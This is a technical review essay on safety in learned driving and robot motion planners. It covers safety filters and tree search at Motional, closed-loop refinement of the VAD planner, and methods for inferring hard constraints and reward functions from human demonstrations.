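The tests of the safety margin were all open-loop. In those nuScenes comparisons, a network called VAD had an average error of 0.72 m and collided in 0.22% of cases. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VAD in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes full of difficult situations. VAD had 117 collisions and completed 21% of the routes successfully. The contrast is large, although the roads are different and the trained networks probably are too.

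Their system, CLRE, leaves the learned planner unchanged and refines each plan before the car follows it. A solver starts from eight or more different initial plans, including braking and swerving, to avoid getting stuck in a local minimum. It minimises a weighted sum of costs such as progress, closeness to other road users and deviation from VAD's plan. CLRE then discards any candidate that would come within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position. If no candidate is left, the car follows the centre of its route. A radar can also slow or stop the car regardless of the plan.

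| Measure, 220 routes | VAD | VAD with CLRE |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 42.3 | 55.9 |
| Average share of route completed | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Successful routes | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| Collisions | 117 | 97 |
| Collisions per km | 8.19 | 5.62 |

The group chose the weights by hand, so the improvement doesn't come from fitting them to human driving. The clearance check contributes to it along with the costs. On the first 36 routes, removing the check raised collisions from 10 to 17, although the car drove almost exactly as far. These are small numbers, but they suggest that the soft penalty for closeness allowed plans that a pass-or-fail check would have rejected.

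Removing the reward for progress instead cut collisions from 10 to 2, but it also cut completed routes from 22 to 15. The car may have avoided some collisions only because it never reached the dangerous part of the route. The balance is also sensitive, since halving the weight on progress changed the chosen plan in 31% of cases. The same trade-off appeared when the group applied CLRE to another network, DriveTransformer, on 11 routes. Collisions fell from 20 to 5, but the average share of the route completed fell from 85% to 71%.

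CLRE's check depends on how accurate the predictions are, and it considers only the most probable movement of each road user. When the group required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable plan rose from 11% to 23%, so they kept the weaker check. It can therefore miss a 10% chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, even though the rule itself is strict. CLRE also adds 100 milliseconds to VAD's 132, and the total is too slow for the simulator's 20 updates per second. The simulator pauses until each plan is ready, but real traffic would keep moving during the delay.

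## Motional in Las Vegas: a learned trajectory score with and without a safety filter

CLRE checks plans that hand-set weights have already shaped. Motional, a self-driving car company mostly owned by Hyundai, put a similar check in front of a score learned from human drivers. Its engineers then drove the planner around Las Vegas with and without the check.

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the planner, which they call DriveIRL. It repeats four steps as the car moves:

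1. Generate a list of candidate trajectories.
2. Remove the ones that a safety filter judges dangerous. (This step is optional.)
3. Score the rest by how closely they resemble what an expert driver would do.
4. Follow the trajectory with the best score.

### Learning the score

The generator applies a range of constant accelerations along the planned route, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². If the car is off the centre of its lane, smooth curves bring it back. A typical scene has 50 to 150 candidate trajectories. The learned part can only choose among these, so most of its mistakes will involve choosing the wrong speed.

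For each candidate, the computer works out features such as the time to a collision, the distance and speed of the car ahead, the highest jerk, and the speed relative to the limit. A small neural network turns the features into a reward r. Training uses the maximum-entropy method, so each candidate's probability is proportional to exp(r). If P(τ*) is the probability of the expert's choice τ*, the training loss for one scene is

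loss = −(1 − P(τ*))² × log P(τ*)

Without the squared factor, this would be the ordinary maximum-entropy loss. The factor reduces the influence of scenes that the network already handles well. It shrinks the loss from 0.105 to 0.001 when P is 0.9, but only from 1.61 to 1.03 when P is 0.2. The difficult scene therefore counts about 1,000 times as much as the easy one, instead of 15 times. This helps because the recordings, 556 hours of expert driving in central Las Vegas, are repetitive. The car never moved in 29% of the scenes, and it followed another vehicle closely in only 6%.

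The expert's exact path is not on the list of candidates, so τ* is the candidate closest to it. That candidate can be dangerous even if the expert drove safely. For example, if the expert rolled forward and then braked firmly behind a stopped car, the closest constant-acceleration trajectory might run into that car. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore removed possibly unsafe candidates before picking τ*. When they left this step out, collisions rose from about 1 to 36 per 1,000 simulated scenes. A planner can learn a fault that its demonstrators didn't have, because the training target only approximates what they did.

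The features mattered even more. Without the time to collision, the planner crashed in about 55 of the 1,000 scenes.

### The filter's rule

The safety filter tests whether the car could follow a candidate trajectory for one second and still stop safely. It assumes every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. After the first second, the car brakes at 2.5 m/s², with its deceleration increasing at no more than 3.5 m/s³. The filter rejects the candidate if the distance to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 m.

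Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s. The car ahead would stop in 14.3 m. By the filter's rule, the gap at the start must then be at least this long:

| What the candidate does in the first second | Gap needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Speeds up at 1 m/s² | 30 m |
| Holds its speed | 21 m |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 14 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 9 m |

At a steady 10 m/s, the filter requires a gap of about two seconds. In the 6% of scenes that Phan-Minh and colleagues labelled as close following, the experts left less than 1.7 seconds, so the filter rules out some of what they did. Engineers chose the filter's numbers, and training on more examples of close following would not change them.

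The car ahead might brake harder than 3.5 m/s², but the rule leaves some margin. If that car braked at 7 m/s², a car 21 m behind that held its speed for the first second could still avoid hitting it by then braking at a little over 4 m/s². A bigger weakness is that the published rule covers only the distance to the vehicle ahead and doesn't check for red lights. It also assumes that a car in the next lane will brake, even though it may be about to cut in.

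In 3,000 simulated test scenes, the filter reduced collisions from about 9 to 3. The car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead in 0.6% of scenes, down from 1.7%, but a drop was expected because the filter uses the same 1.5 m threshold. The scores for comfort and progress each dropped by about 0.015 out of 1.

The first road test, on the Las Vegas Strip, was very short. DriveIRL drove 8.8 miles without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove 6.9 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it. Even if the filter had made no difference, there would have been about a one in five chance of driving 6.9 miles without a takeover for undesired behaviour.

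### Candidates from a tree search

DriveIRL's generator later switched from constant accelerations to a fixed set of target distances. Tomov and colleagues found that most of the resulting candidates braked or accelerated too much for the scene. Their planner, TreeIRL, keeps the learned score but generates candidates with Monte Carlo tree search.

The search treats driving as a series of choices. Every half second, the car can change its acceleration in one of five ways. Over eight seconds, that makes 16 choices and about 150 billion possible sequences. The search examines a tiny fraction of them:

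1. Start from the car's present state and pick an option at each branching point, favouring options that have turned out well or that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching an untried option, simulate the remaining seconds with the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple car-following formula that did well on nuPlan.
3. Add up the costs along the way, and update the average result of every option on the path.
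4. Repeat until the search has done this 400 times.

In step 1, the search picks the option with the highest value of

average result + 0.2 × √((n + 1) / (nₐ + 1))

where n is the number of times the search has tried any option at that point, and nₐ is the number of times it has tried this one. After 99 tries, the second term is 2 for an untried option and 0.28 for one that has had 49 tries.

TreeIRL then collects 100 trajectories, starting with the most visited branches, and uses the learned score to choose among them. An ordinary tree search would instead carry out the best first step. Generating the trajectories takes about 10 milliseconds. When Tomov and colleagues used a neural network for the simulations in step 2, generating them took more than half a second, which is too slow for a car that needs ten plans a second.

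Engineers set the weights in the search by hand. The penalty is 10 × (closing speed)² for hitting the car ahead, 10 × (2 − gap)² for coming within 2 m of it, and only 0.1 for each metre per second above or below the speed limit. Acceleration and jerk also have small weights. Driving 5 m/s below the limit for the whole eight seconds therefore adds 8 points, while hitting the car ahead adds 10 at 1 m/s and 250 at 5 m/s.

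Training can't lower any of these weights, but the penalties are still soft. Tomov and colleagues describe no pass-or-fail check between the search and the learned score. The search should make dangerous candidates rare, but it doesn't exclude them, and the learned score determines the final choice.

Hand-set weights can also have faults. The speed term penalises driving 1 m/s over the limit no more than 1 m/s under it. On nuPlan's measure of speeding, where 0 means none, the tree search alone scored 0.28, TreeIRL 0.20 and DriveIRL 0.12. The score learned from human drivers seems to have reduced the search's speeding here.

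### Results in simulation

Tomov and colleagues compared four planners: DriveIRL, DriveIRL with the filter (DriveIRL-Safe), the tree search alone, and TreeIRL. They trained the learned scores on 1,360 hours of expert driving. All four planners control only the car's speed along the centre of a lane, so the comparison doesn't cover lane changes or steering around an obstacle.

The first test used 7,051 nuPlan scenes from Las Vegas, with replayed traffic. All four planners had a collision rate of 0.01. Because that rate is rounded, each planner could have had anywhere from about 35 to 105 collisions, so one could have crashed three times as often as another without the table showing it.

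A second test used 134 difficult cut-ins, in which another car suddenly appears a short distance ahead. The collision counts here are calculated from the published rates.

| Measure | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Approximate collisions | 46 | 21 | 42 | 25 |
| Comfort score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
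| Average distance from human's path | 5.50 m | 3.30 m | 6.60 m | 5.28 m |

The filter halved DriveIRL's collisions. DriveIRL-Safe and TreeIRL differed by about four collisions, which could easily be chance. The filter also brought the car closer to the human's path, even though it overrides a score trained to imitate humans. The human drivers presumably slowed down for the cut-ins, and without the filter the car often didn't slow down enough.

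DriveIRL-Safe still crashed in 16% of these scenes, and nuPlan counts only collisions that the car could have avoided by slowing down. The filter may have reacted too late, since a car in the next lane doesn't count as the vehicle ahead until it changes lanes.

The group also ran 717 simulations of the whole driving system, with more realistic vehicle physics. Front collision rates were 0.05 for DriveIRL, 0.04 for the tree search, and 0.03 for both DriveIRL-Safe and TreeIRL. The rate of running red lights was 0.04 for DriveIRL with or without the filter, and 0.01 for the tree search and TreeIRL, which treat crossing a red light like hitting a car.

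### Results on the road

The group then tested all four planners on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over. They published miles per takeover, from which we can work out the number of takeovers and most of their causes.

| Measure | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 1.43 | 6.76 | 7.68 | 17.89 |
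| Safety takeovers | 45 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Too close to the car ahead | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cut-ins | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Other causes | 0 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Counting all safety takeovers, TreeIRL improved on DriveIRL about twelvefold. Tomov and colleagues write that its safety was close to two orders of magnitude better, but this holds only for keeping distance from the car ahead, where DriveIRL failed once every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL didn't fail in 268 miles.

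Even the narrower claim is based on zero failures in 268 miles. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a true rate as high as one failure every 90 miles, which would be about 35 times lower than DriveIRL's. The filter by itself did nearly as well, with one such failure in 88 miles.

The other comparisons also rest on few events. If takeovers are independent, the filter reduced their rate by a factor of about 2.5 to 9, at 95% confidence. TreeIRL's advantage is a factor of 1.3 to 5.6 over DriveIRL-Safe and 1.1 to 4.7 over the tree search alone. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one congested afternoon or one nervous safety driver can produce a cluster of takeovers.

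Eleven of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers fall outside the three causes that the group lists, and it is hard to judge how safe the planner was without knowing what happened in them. DriveIRL had no takeovers outside those causes, perhaps because its drivers had to take over for more obvious reasons first.

A takeover also reflects the safety driver's judgement. When the group simulated the drives without the takeovers, a substantial number did not end in a collision. Tomov and colleagues defend the measure as closer to what a passenger feels, which is reasonable, but it means a planner can improve its record just by seeming safer. The safety drivers may also have trusted some planners more than others, and the paper mentions no attempt to hide from them which one was driving.

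The planners also differed in the software that turned their plans into vehicle commands. DriveIRL and DriveIRL-Safe used a system called Lab2Car, while the tree search and TreeIRL used a lighter one called the Smoother. The group chose these pairings because each planner had worked better that way in earlier tests. But when running DriveIRL, the full system took up to 247 milliseconds per plan with Lab2Car and at most 26 with the Smoother. A car at the Strip's speed limit of 15 m/s travels 3.7 m in 247 milliseconds, so some of TreeIRL's advantage over the two DriveIRL versions may come from faster reactions.

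DriveIRL and DriveIRL-Safe both used Lab2Car, so the delay can't explain the difference between them, and comparing them gives the best evidence about the filter. The filter reduced takeovers in the situations its rule covers. Takeovers for getting too close to the car ahead fell from 25 to 1, and those for cut-ins fell from 12 to 2, even though DriveIRL-Safe drove somewhat farther. Takeovers at traffic lights barely changed, from 8 to 7, and made up more than half of the 13 that remained with the filter.

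### What the filter cost

The test team also recorded when the car drove too slowly or uncomfortably. For the last row, a program detected harsh braking in the car's logs. All figures are miles per event, so higher is better.

| Event | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving too slowly | 5.9 | 2.8 | None in 116 | 134 |
| Any discomfort | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
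| Jerky driving | 6.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| Harsh braking, according to the team | 5.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| Harsh braking, according to the logs | 4.3 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 9.6 |

With the filter, the team complained about slow driving twice as often and about jerky driving three times as often. The logs don't show more harsh braking with the filter, but braking by the safety drivers may have distorted the comparison. DriveIRL had 45 takeovers in 64 miles without the filter, and a driver who takes over to prevent a crash usually brakes suddenly.

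The simulations avoid this problem because nobody takes over. In them, the filter lowered the comfort score from 0.99 to 0.93 in the ordinary nuPlan scenes and from 0.86 to 0.75 in the cut-ins. In the more realistic simulator, sudden taps on the brake rose from 0.18 to 0.32 per run, and the rate of other cars hitting the planner's car from behind rose from 0.16 to 0.28. Tomov and colleagues treat these rear collisions as a sign of slow driving, since replayed cars can't brake. But on a real road, a driver following too closely might also fail to stop in time.

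The filter causes discomfort by removing gentle candidates. Suppose a car cuts in 9 m ahead while both cars are driving at 10 m/s. By the calculation above, the filter rejects every candidate that brakes at less than about 2 m/s² in the first second, including the one a human might choose after judging that the other driver has no reason to brake. The planner can then choose only from the harder-braking candidates that the generator produced. According to Tomov and colleagues, the filter sometimes rejects every candidate.

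The rule can also slow the car's progress in steady traffic. It makes the car drive as if the vehicle ahead were always about to brake hard, so the car drops back until the gap is about two seconds. On a crowded road, another driver may then move into the gap, and the car has to drop back again.

A looser rule would leave more candidates but give up some protection. A better generator avoids this tradeoff. The tree search concentrates on trajectories that suit the scene, so the planner can use the score to choose between several versions of the same manoeuvre, such as braking slightly earlier or more smoothly. In the cut-ins, TreeIRL had about as few collisions as DriveIRL-Safe and a higher comfort score (0.87 versus 0.75).

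### Learned preferences and fixed checks

The Las Vegas tests support keeping a fixed safety check outside the part of the planner that learns from people. DriveIRL learned from skilled drivers, and its features included time to collision, yet without the check its safety driver had to intervene every mile and a half. Adding the check, a single short rule, removed most of those interventions without changing the learned score.

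The learned score improved safety as well as comfort, so the results don't justify leaving safety to the check alone. The tree search alone and TreeIRL both used the Smoother, so the difference between their results shows what the learned score adds. Jerky driving fell from about 41 events in 116 miles with the tree search alone to 20 in 268 with TreeIRL, as one would expect from a score that prefers human-like driving. Collisions in the cut-ins also fell, from about 42 to 25, and takeovers became less than half as frequent. Expert drivers apparently avoid some dangers that the hand-set costs describe poorly.

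Nobody reports a test of TreeIRL with DriveIRL's filter applied to its 100 candidates. This combination might avoid some of TreeIRL's 25 collisions in the cut-ins. With more suitable candidates available, the filter might also reduce comfort less than it did in DriveIRL-Safe.

Everyone who wrote the TreeIRL paper works for Motional, which also supplied the cars and wrote its own version of Gigaflow, one of the competing planners. The company had less reason to make DriveIRL look bad, since it had developed that planner too. Still, the paper describes the road results as favouring TreeIRL "across all metrics", although its own table lists mild uncomfortable braking once every 16 miles with TreeIRL and only once in 64 miles with DriveIRL.

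### Motional after TreeIRL

Motional has since moved towards larger learned models. In July 2025, its chief executive argued in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* (Major, 2025) that a fully end-to-end system, which learns the whole task from sensor data to driving, might get 80% to 95% of the way but not far enough to remove the driver. She said that Motional combines its new models with "tried and true safety backstops", but did not explain what these are. In a presentation in Las Vegas in January 2026, she placed the company "somewhere in the middle" between many specialised models and an end-to-end system (Tech Brew, 2026). *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch* (Chea, 2026) reports that the company plans to move towards end-to-end motion planning. On Chea's test ride along the Strip, the car waited behind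 a badly parked truck until the way was clear.

Motional and Uber announced on December 2, 2026 that they were removing the safety drivers from their Las Vegas robotaxis. The cars serve the downtown district, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Motional first had its safety assessed by Hyundai, Uber and the testing firm TÜV SÜD, according to its *Put to the Test*. Hyundai and Uber have a commercial interest in the launch.

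The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the pilot programme covered more than 1 million miles, over 3,700 times the distance of the TreeIRL test. The article gives no takeover rate for those miles, and none of the reports on the launch states whether the cars use DriveIRL's filter or TreeIRL's search. Without a safety driver, there will be no more takeovers of this kind to count, so a later comparison would have to use crashes or near misses from the cars' logs.

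## Learning limits instead of weights: what safe demonstrations can establish

Motional's engineers wrote their safety filter by hand, but engineers can't foresee every place a car or robot must avoid, such as the scene of an accident. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, instead inferred hard constraints from the paths of an expert who obeys them. They assumed the cost function was known, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the constraints as given and infers the cost function.

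### The shortcut the expert didn't take

Suppose an expert who wants the shortest path drives 14 m to a goal. The vehicle could also have reached it by a 10 m path, which crosses two map cells, p and q, that nobody has driven through. If both cells were allowed, the expert would have taken the shorter path, so at least one must be forbidden. On a later trip, the expert drives through p.

| p | q | After the first drive | After the second drive |
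|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Forbidden | Allowed | Possible | Ruled out |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Possible | Ruled out |
| Allowed | Forbidden | Possible | Possible |

We now know that q is forbidden, although nobody has driven there or labelled it as dangerous.

Doing this at scale requires many paths that score better than the demonstration. Chou and colleagues find them by hit-and-run sampling. The computer starts with one such path and changes it by a random amount in a random direction, making sure that the new path still scores better than the demonstration and that the vehicle can follow it. It then repeats this from the new path.

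A long shortcut reveals little about which cells are forbidden. If it crosses ten unknown cells, it rules out only the maps in which all ten are allowed, or one map in 1,024. The computer therefore keeps most of the demonstration fixed and replaces a short stretch. If the replacement crosses only one unknown cell, that cell must be forbidden, which can rule out half of the remaining maps.

An integer program then looks for a map that fits all the evidence. Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The map must satisfy

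Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper path

Usually many maps fit the demonstrations. To find the cells that are forbidden in all of them, the computer marks one cell as allowed and tries to solve the program again. If no solution exists, the cell is certainly forbidden. The computer repeats this for every cell that no demonstration has crossed. It can also pick the smoothest map that fits, which gave fuller results in the experiments but comes with no guarantee.

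Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. At the start, more than 33 million maps were possible.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps left, from demonstrated cells alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Maps left, with cheaper paths as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three maps differ in only two cells, and no further trip can show which map is correct. Both cells are in fact forbidden, so no safe demonstration crosses either one, and every shortcut through one also goes through the other.

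### The outer shell of the forbidden region

Even unlimited demonstrations reveal only part of a forbidden region with certainty. Chou and colleagues prove that if the vehicle moves at most Δx per time step, every state that safe demonstrations can prove forbidden lies within Δx of the region's edge. Proving that one point on a shortcut is forbidden requires knowing that all the others are safe, including the point just before it, so the forbidden point is at most one step from a safe one. For a robot that moves at 2 m/s and plans ten times a second, Δx is 20 cm.

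A complete shell would keep the robot out, because no single step could jump over it. But demonstrations often reveal only pieces of the shell. When the objective is to minimize path length, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it provides no evidence about forbidden cells. Long straight walls are also hard to learn, because any shortcut through a wall has several points inside the wall.

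The guarantee covers only the cells the computer lists as forbidden. A robot that treats all other cells as allowed can still hit an obstacle that no demonstration revealed. The guarantee also requires the grid to line up with the edges of the forbidden region and the computer to sample paths finely enough. In an experiment with a simulated car, the computer wrongly marked as forbidden a cluster of cells outside the real obstacle.

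A limit on a feature can carry over to new places better than a limit on map cells. In another simulation, a robot would slip on slopes of 0.05 or more. The method recovered this limit exactly from a single path that a planning algorithm had generated across hilly ground. The robot could apply the limit to any hill with a known slope. The limit would not help on a gentle slope covered in ice, because slope was the only feature.

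### When the cost weights are unknown

The 2018 method needs the expert's exact cost function, which engineers rarely have. It also needs a grid, which Chou and colleagues call its largest shortcoming. For a robot arm with seven joints and 100 values per joint, the grid would have 100 trillion cells.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, removed both requirements. They describe forbidden regions as a few boxes with unknown edges, and they use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold when no small change to a path can lower its cost without breaking a constraint. If g ≤ 0 is the constraint, the conditions include

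∇cost + λ∇g = 0, λ ≥ 0, and λ × g = 0

The multiplier λ measures how hard the constraint pushes against the path. It can be above zero only where the path touches the limit.

Suppose a car swings out y metres from a straight line to get around something. Its cost is γy², where the weight γ is unknown, and an unknown limit θ requires y to be at least θ, so g = θ − y. The first condition becomes 2γy − λ = 0. The expert swings out 1 m, so λ = 2γ. If γ is positive, λ is too, so the path touches the limit and θ is 1, which we can conclude without knowing the value of γ. But if γ could be zero, λ could be zero too, and θ could be anything up to 1.

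How much the method can learn depends more on the range of possible motives than on the number of unknown weights. In one test, Chou and colleagues allowed two weights to be negative, so the expert might have wanted a longer path. The method learned nothing, because that preference could explain the detours without any obstacle. It recovered the obstacle exactly with twenty unknown weights when all of them had to be positive.

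The computer can also check any point by adding an assumption to the program. The point is guaranteed safe if no solution exists in which it is forbidden, and guaranteed unsafe if none exists in which it is allowed. Otherwise the answer is unknown. A planner that stays within the guaranteed-safe points obeys the real constraints, provided that the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions and the forbidden region has the assumed shape. Chou and colleagues found it difficult to give a guarantee for suboptimal demonstrations, although their results still tended to be cautious.

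The method was tested on two simulated robots. The first was a bartending arm with seven joints, which had to keep a drink upright, avoid the furniture and stay out of a box-shaped space around the customer. People gave five imperfect demonstrations in virtual reality. The method found all 15 unknown limits in 17 seconds, and its safe and unsafe regions matched the true ones. An earlier method based on sampling shortcuts didn't learn that the arm had to avoid the bar top or the cabinet.

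The second was a four-rotor drone carrying a delicate load between buildings. It had 23 unknown limits on its position, tilt, turning rates and motor commands. Six demonstrations were enough to plan new safe flights, even though each cost weight could be anywhere from 0.01 to 3. The sampling method did about as well on the simpler limits but did poorly on the buildings, despite having the exact weights.

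These results are impressive, but they don't cover the hardest case, in which the demonstrations are imperfect and the weights are unknown. An engineer with recordings of ordinary drivers would face both problems. The method was given the cost function of the people who demonstrated the arm's task. For the quadrotor, it had to work without knowing the weights, but the demonstrations were computer-generated and perfectly consistent.

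### Planning when several limits remain possible

If the demonstrations don't touch many of the limits, the guaranteed-safe region may be too small or too fragmented for the robot to plan a path through it. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) lets the robot accept a chosen amount of risk instead.

Their method finds every set of limits that fits the demonstrations and, in their experiments, treats all of them as equally likely. Suppose the far edge of an obstacle could be anywhere from 2 m to 6 m away. A path that passes at 5 m is then safe with a probability of 75%. A planner that requires a 90% probability of safety has to pass at 5.6 m or more. As the robot moves, its sensors rule out some possibilities, and it plans again.

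Chou and colleagues prove that their main planner meets the required probability, but only under the assumed belief. If most obstacles of this kind actually end near 6 m, the risk of the path at 5.6 m is much higher than 10%. For more complicated robots, the planner works with a random sample of possible limits and has no such guarantee.

In the first test, a simulated quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size after a single demonstration. It broke an average of 0.54 limits per flight, compared with 1.30 for a planner that sampled possible limits and tried to obey as many as it could, and 9.10 for one that ignored uncertain limits until it hit them. Chou and colleagues gave the quadrotor too little time to avoid every possible violation, but about one violation every two flights would still be unacceptable if the limits were the walls of buildings. They also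 drew the true limits from the same distribution that their planner assumed, which made its probabilities as accurate as they could be.

In a second test, a robot arm had to reach around a shelf, using two demonstrations. The arm bumped into a box that wasn't in its model. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain all the evidence, so the method added another and replanned. The joints moved a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 without demonstrations and 143.31 for a planner that ignored uncertain obstacles. Planning took 5 to 20 minutes.

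In a third test, a quadrotor flew through a maze with five partly known obstacles. Its average control effort was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that used only space guaranteed to be safe. The quadrotor also had a laser sensor with a range of 2 m, and Chou and colleagues added a rule against entering any state from which it could no longer avoid a collision. Its protection against crashes therefore came from a fixed check on sensor data, while the demonstrations helped it choose a good route.

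### When the expert is wrong

These methods treat everything the expert does as evidence about what is allowed. Suppose p is a patch of thin ice and q is solid ground. One expert drives around both, and another drives across the ice, which happens to hold. The program marks p as allowed and concludes with certainty that q is forbidden, because only q is left to explain the first expert's detour. Both conclusions are wrong because of one careless drive, and marking the ice as allowed could be fatal.

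An over-cautious expert causes a less dangerous problem. If p and q are both solid but the expert goes around them out of habit, the program will still mark at least one as forbidden. A later drive through both cells can correct this, because the 2018 method discards a shortcut when a demonstration contradicts the conclusion drawn from it. The method can't correct the thin-ice error in a similar way, because it never overrules a demonstration.

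Caution can also look like a hard limit. In the KKT example, the driver may have swung out by 1 m because it felt comfortable. If the cost function has no term for comfort, the method will set the limit at 1 m, and the robot will not go through a gap that allows a swing of only 0.9 m.

Experts who drive inefficiently create false limits too. If the expert's cost may be up to a fraction δ above the optimum, only paths that cost less than

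expert's cost / (1 + δ)

are certain to break a constraint. For the 14 m drive and a δ of 10%, the threshold is 12.7 m. The 10 m shortcut still proves that something is forbidden, but a 13 m one proves nothing. With a δ of 40% or more, the 10 m shortcut proves nothing either. Engineers have to choose δ themselves, and Crusher's operators, who often took unnecessary detours, show why zero would be a poor choice.

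Chou and colleagues tried this in 2018 with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any path as certainly unsafe if its cost was at least 10% lower than that of the person's path. As the difference in cost shrank below 10%, the probability they assigned to a path being unsafe fell steadily to zero. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they expected because some of the labels were probably wrong.

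### Learning from failures and corrections

Failed drives provide evidence that doesn't depend on the expert's efficiency. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, learn a function h that should be positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. A person only has to label whole drives as failures or successes, and can also rank the successes by how safe they felt.

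The method starts by labeling every point on a failed drive unsafe, but it can relax this label in exchange for a penalty. Points that also lie on successful drives must be safe, so the method attributes the failure to the remaining points. If one drive passes through p and q and crashes, and another passes through p without trouble, the method attributes the crash to q. The reasoning is the same as in the shortcut example, except that the evidence of an unsafe point is a crash rather than the assumption that the expert would have taken the shortcut if it were safe.

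In a simulation with one round obstacle, the method found the unsafe region from drives that ended at the point of collision. It also rated another area as less safe because too few successful drives had crossed it. The simulation calculated the safety ratings of successful drives from their true distance to the obstacle, which is more precise than any person's rating. Prabhakar and Billard describe the results as preliminary. They had yet to test the method on a real wheelchair or develop formal guarantees for it. The method needs examples of failure, which can be collected safely in simulation but not on a road.

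Corrections can supply information before anything goes wrong. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a person watches the robot and pushes it in a safer direction when necessary. The method uses only the direction of the push, so the person doesn't have to judge how far the robot should turn.

The method begins with a range of possible values for each of r safety parameters, which together form a box. After each correction, it removes every set of values under which the push would have made the plan worse or the robot would already have been unsafe. The robot then continues with values from the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining space. Xie and colleagues prove that each correction removes at least 1/r of that space, which limits the number of corrections to

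K = ln(V_ok / V_start) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

where V_start is the volume of the initial box and V_ok is the volume of a ball of values that the person would accept. If each range is 10 wide and the ball has a radius of 0.5, the limit is 19 corrections for three parameters and 276 for ten. In tests that included two simulation games and a real robot arm pouring water, people needed tens of corrections.

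If no values in the initial box match what the person wants, the method can detect this and report failure, which helps protect against a badly chosen set of features.

The method needs an attentive supervisor rather than an excellent driver. Its proof assumes that corrections point in a helpful direction on average, and that people make them while the robot is still within the limits they have in mind. A person who notices a danger too late violates the second assumption. The method also never restores values it has removed, so a correction in the wrong direction can eliminate the right ones.

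### Which cost functions transfer

Learning the limits doesn't determine which cost function to use within them. Suppose a driver always turns left in a town where left turns lead to quiet roads and right turns lead to busy ones. A cost function that penalises busy roads and one that penalises right turns both fit this behaviour, and we can't distinguish them with more recordings from the same town. In a town where right turns lead to the quiet roads, the first would send the car right and the second would send it left.

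Two cost functions lead a planner to the same choice if they differ by the same amount on every path it could take. For example, a penalty for crossing a bridge has no effect when every route uses that bridge. But if a second bridge is built, the penalty can change the route. Whether a learned cost transfers to new dynamics or constraints therefore depends on what changes, and the recordings may contain no evidence about that change.

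Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider three models of an expert, including one who always acts optimally and one who chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Under all three, many reward functions fit the expert's behavior, even if we know that behavior exactly.

New constraints cause a similar problem. If a driver always takes road A and the city closes it, the recordings don't show whether B or C is the better replacement. A less consistent driver can be more informative. If the driver sometimes took the other roads, and took B three times as often as C, the maximum-entropy model implies that B scores about 1.1 points better than C.

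Without more varied demonstrations, the engineer needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli group existing methods into three kinds. Some pick any reward that fits, which works only if they happen to pick a good one. Others choose the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall across those rewards, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The rest choose the plan with the smallest average shortfall, as Lazzati and Metelli do.

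The average is easier to compute than it looks. For a reward r, a plan's shortfall is

V(best plan, r) − V(this plan, r)

where V is the total expected reward. The first term doesn't depend on which plan we choose, so minimising the average shortfall means maximising the average of the second term. V is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the plan collects it. Averaging V over many reward functions therefore gives the same result as calculating V once with the average reward function. This average is called the centroid, and an ordinary planner can use it directly.

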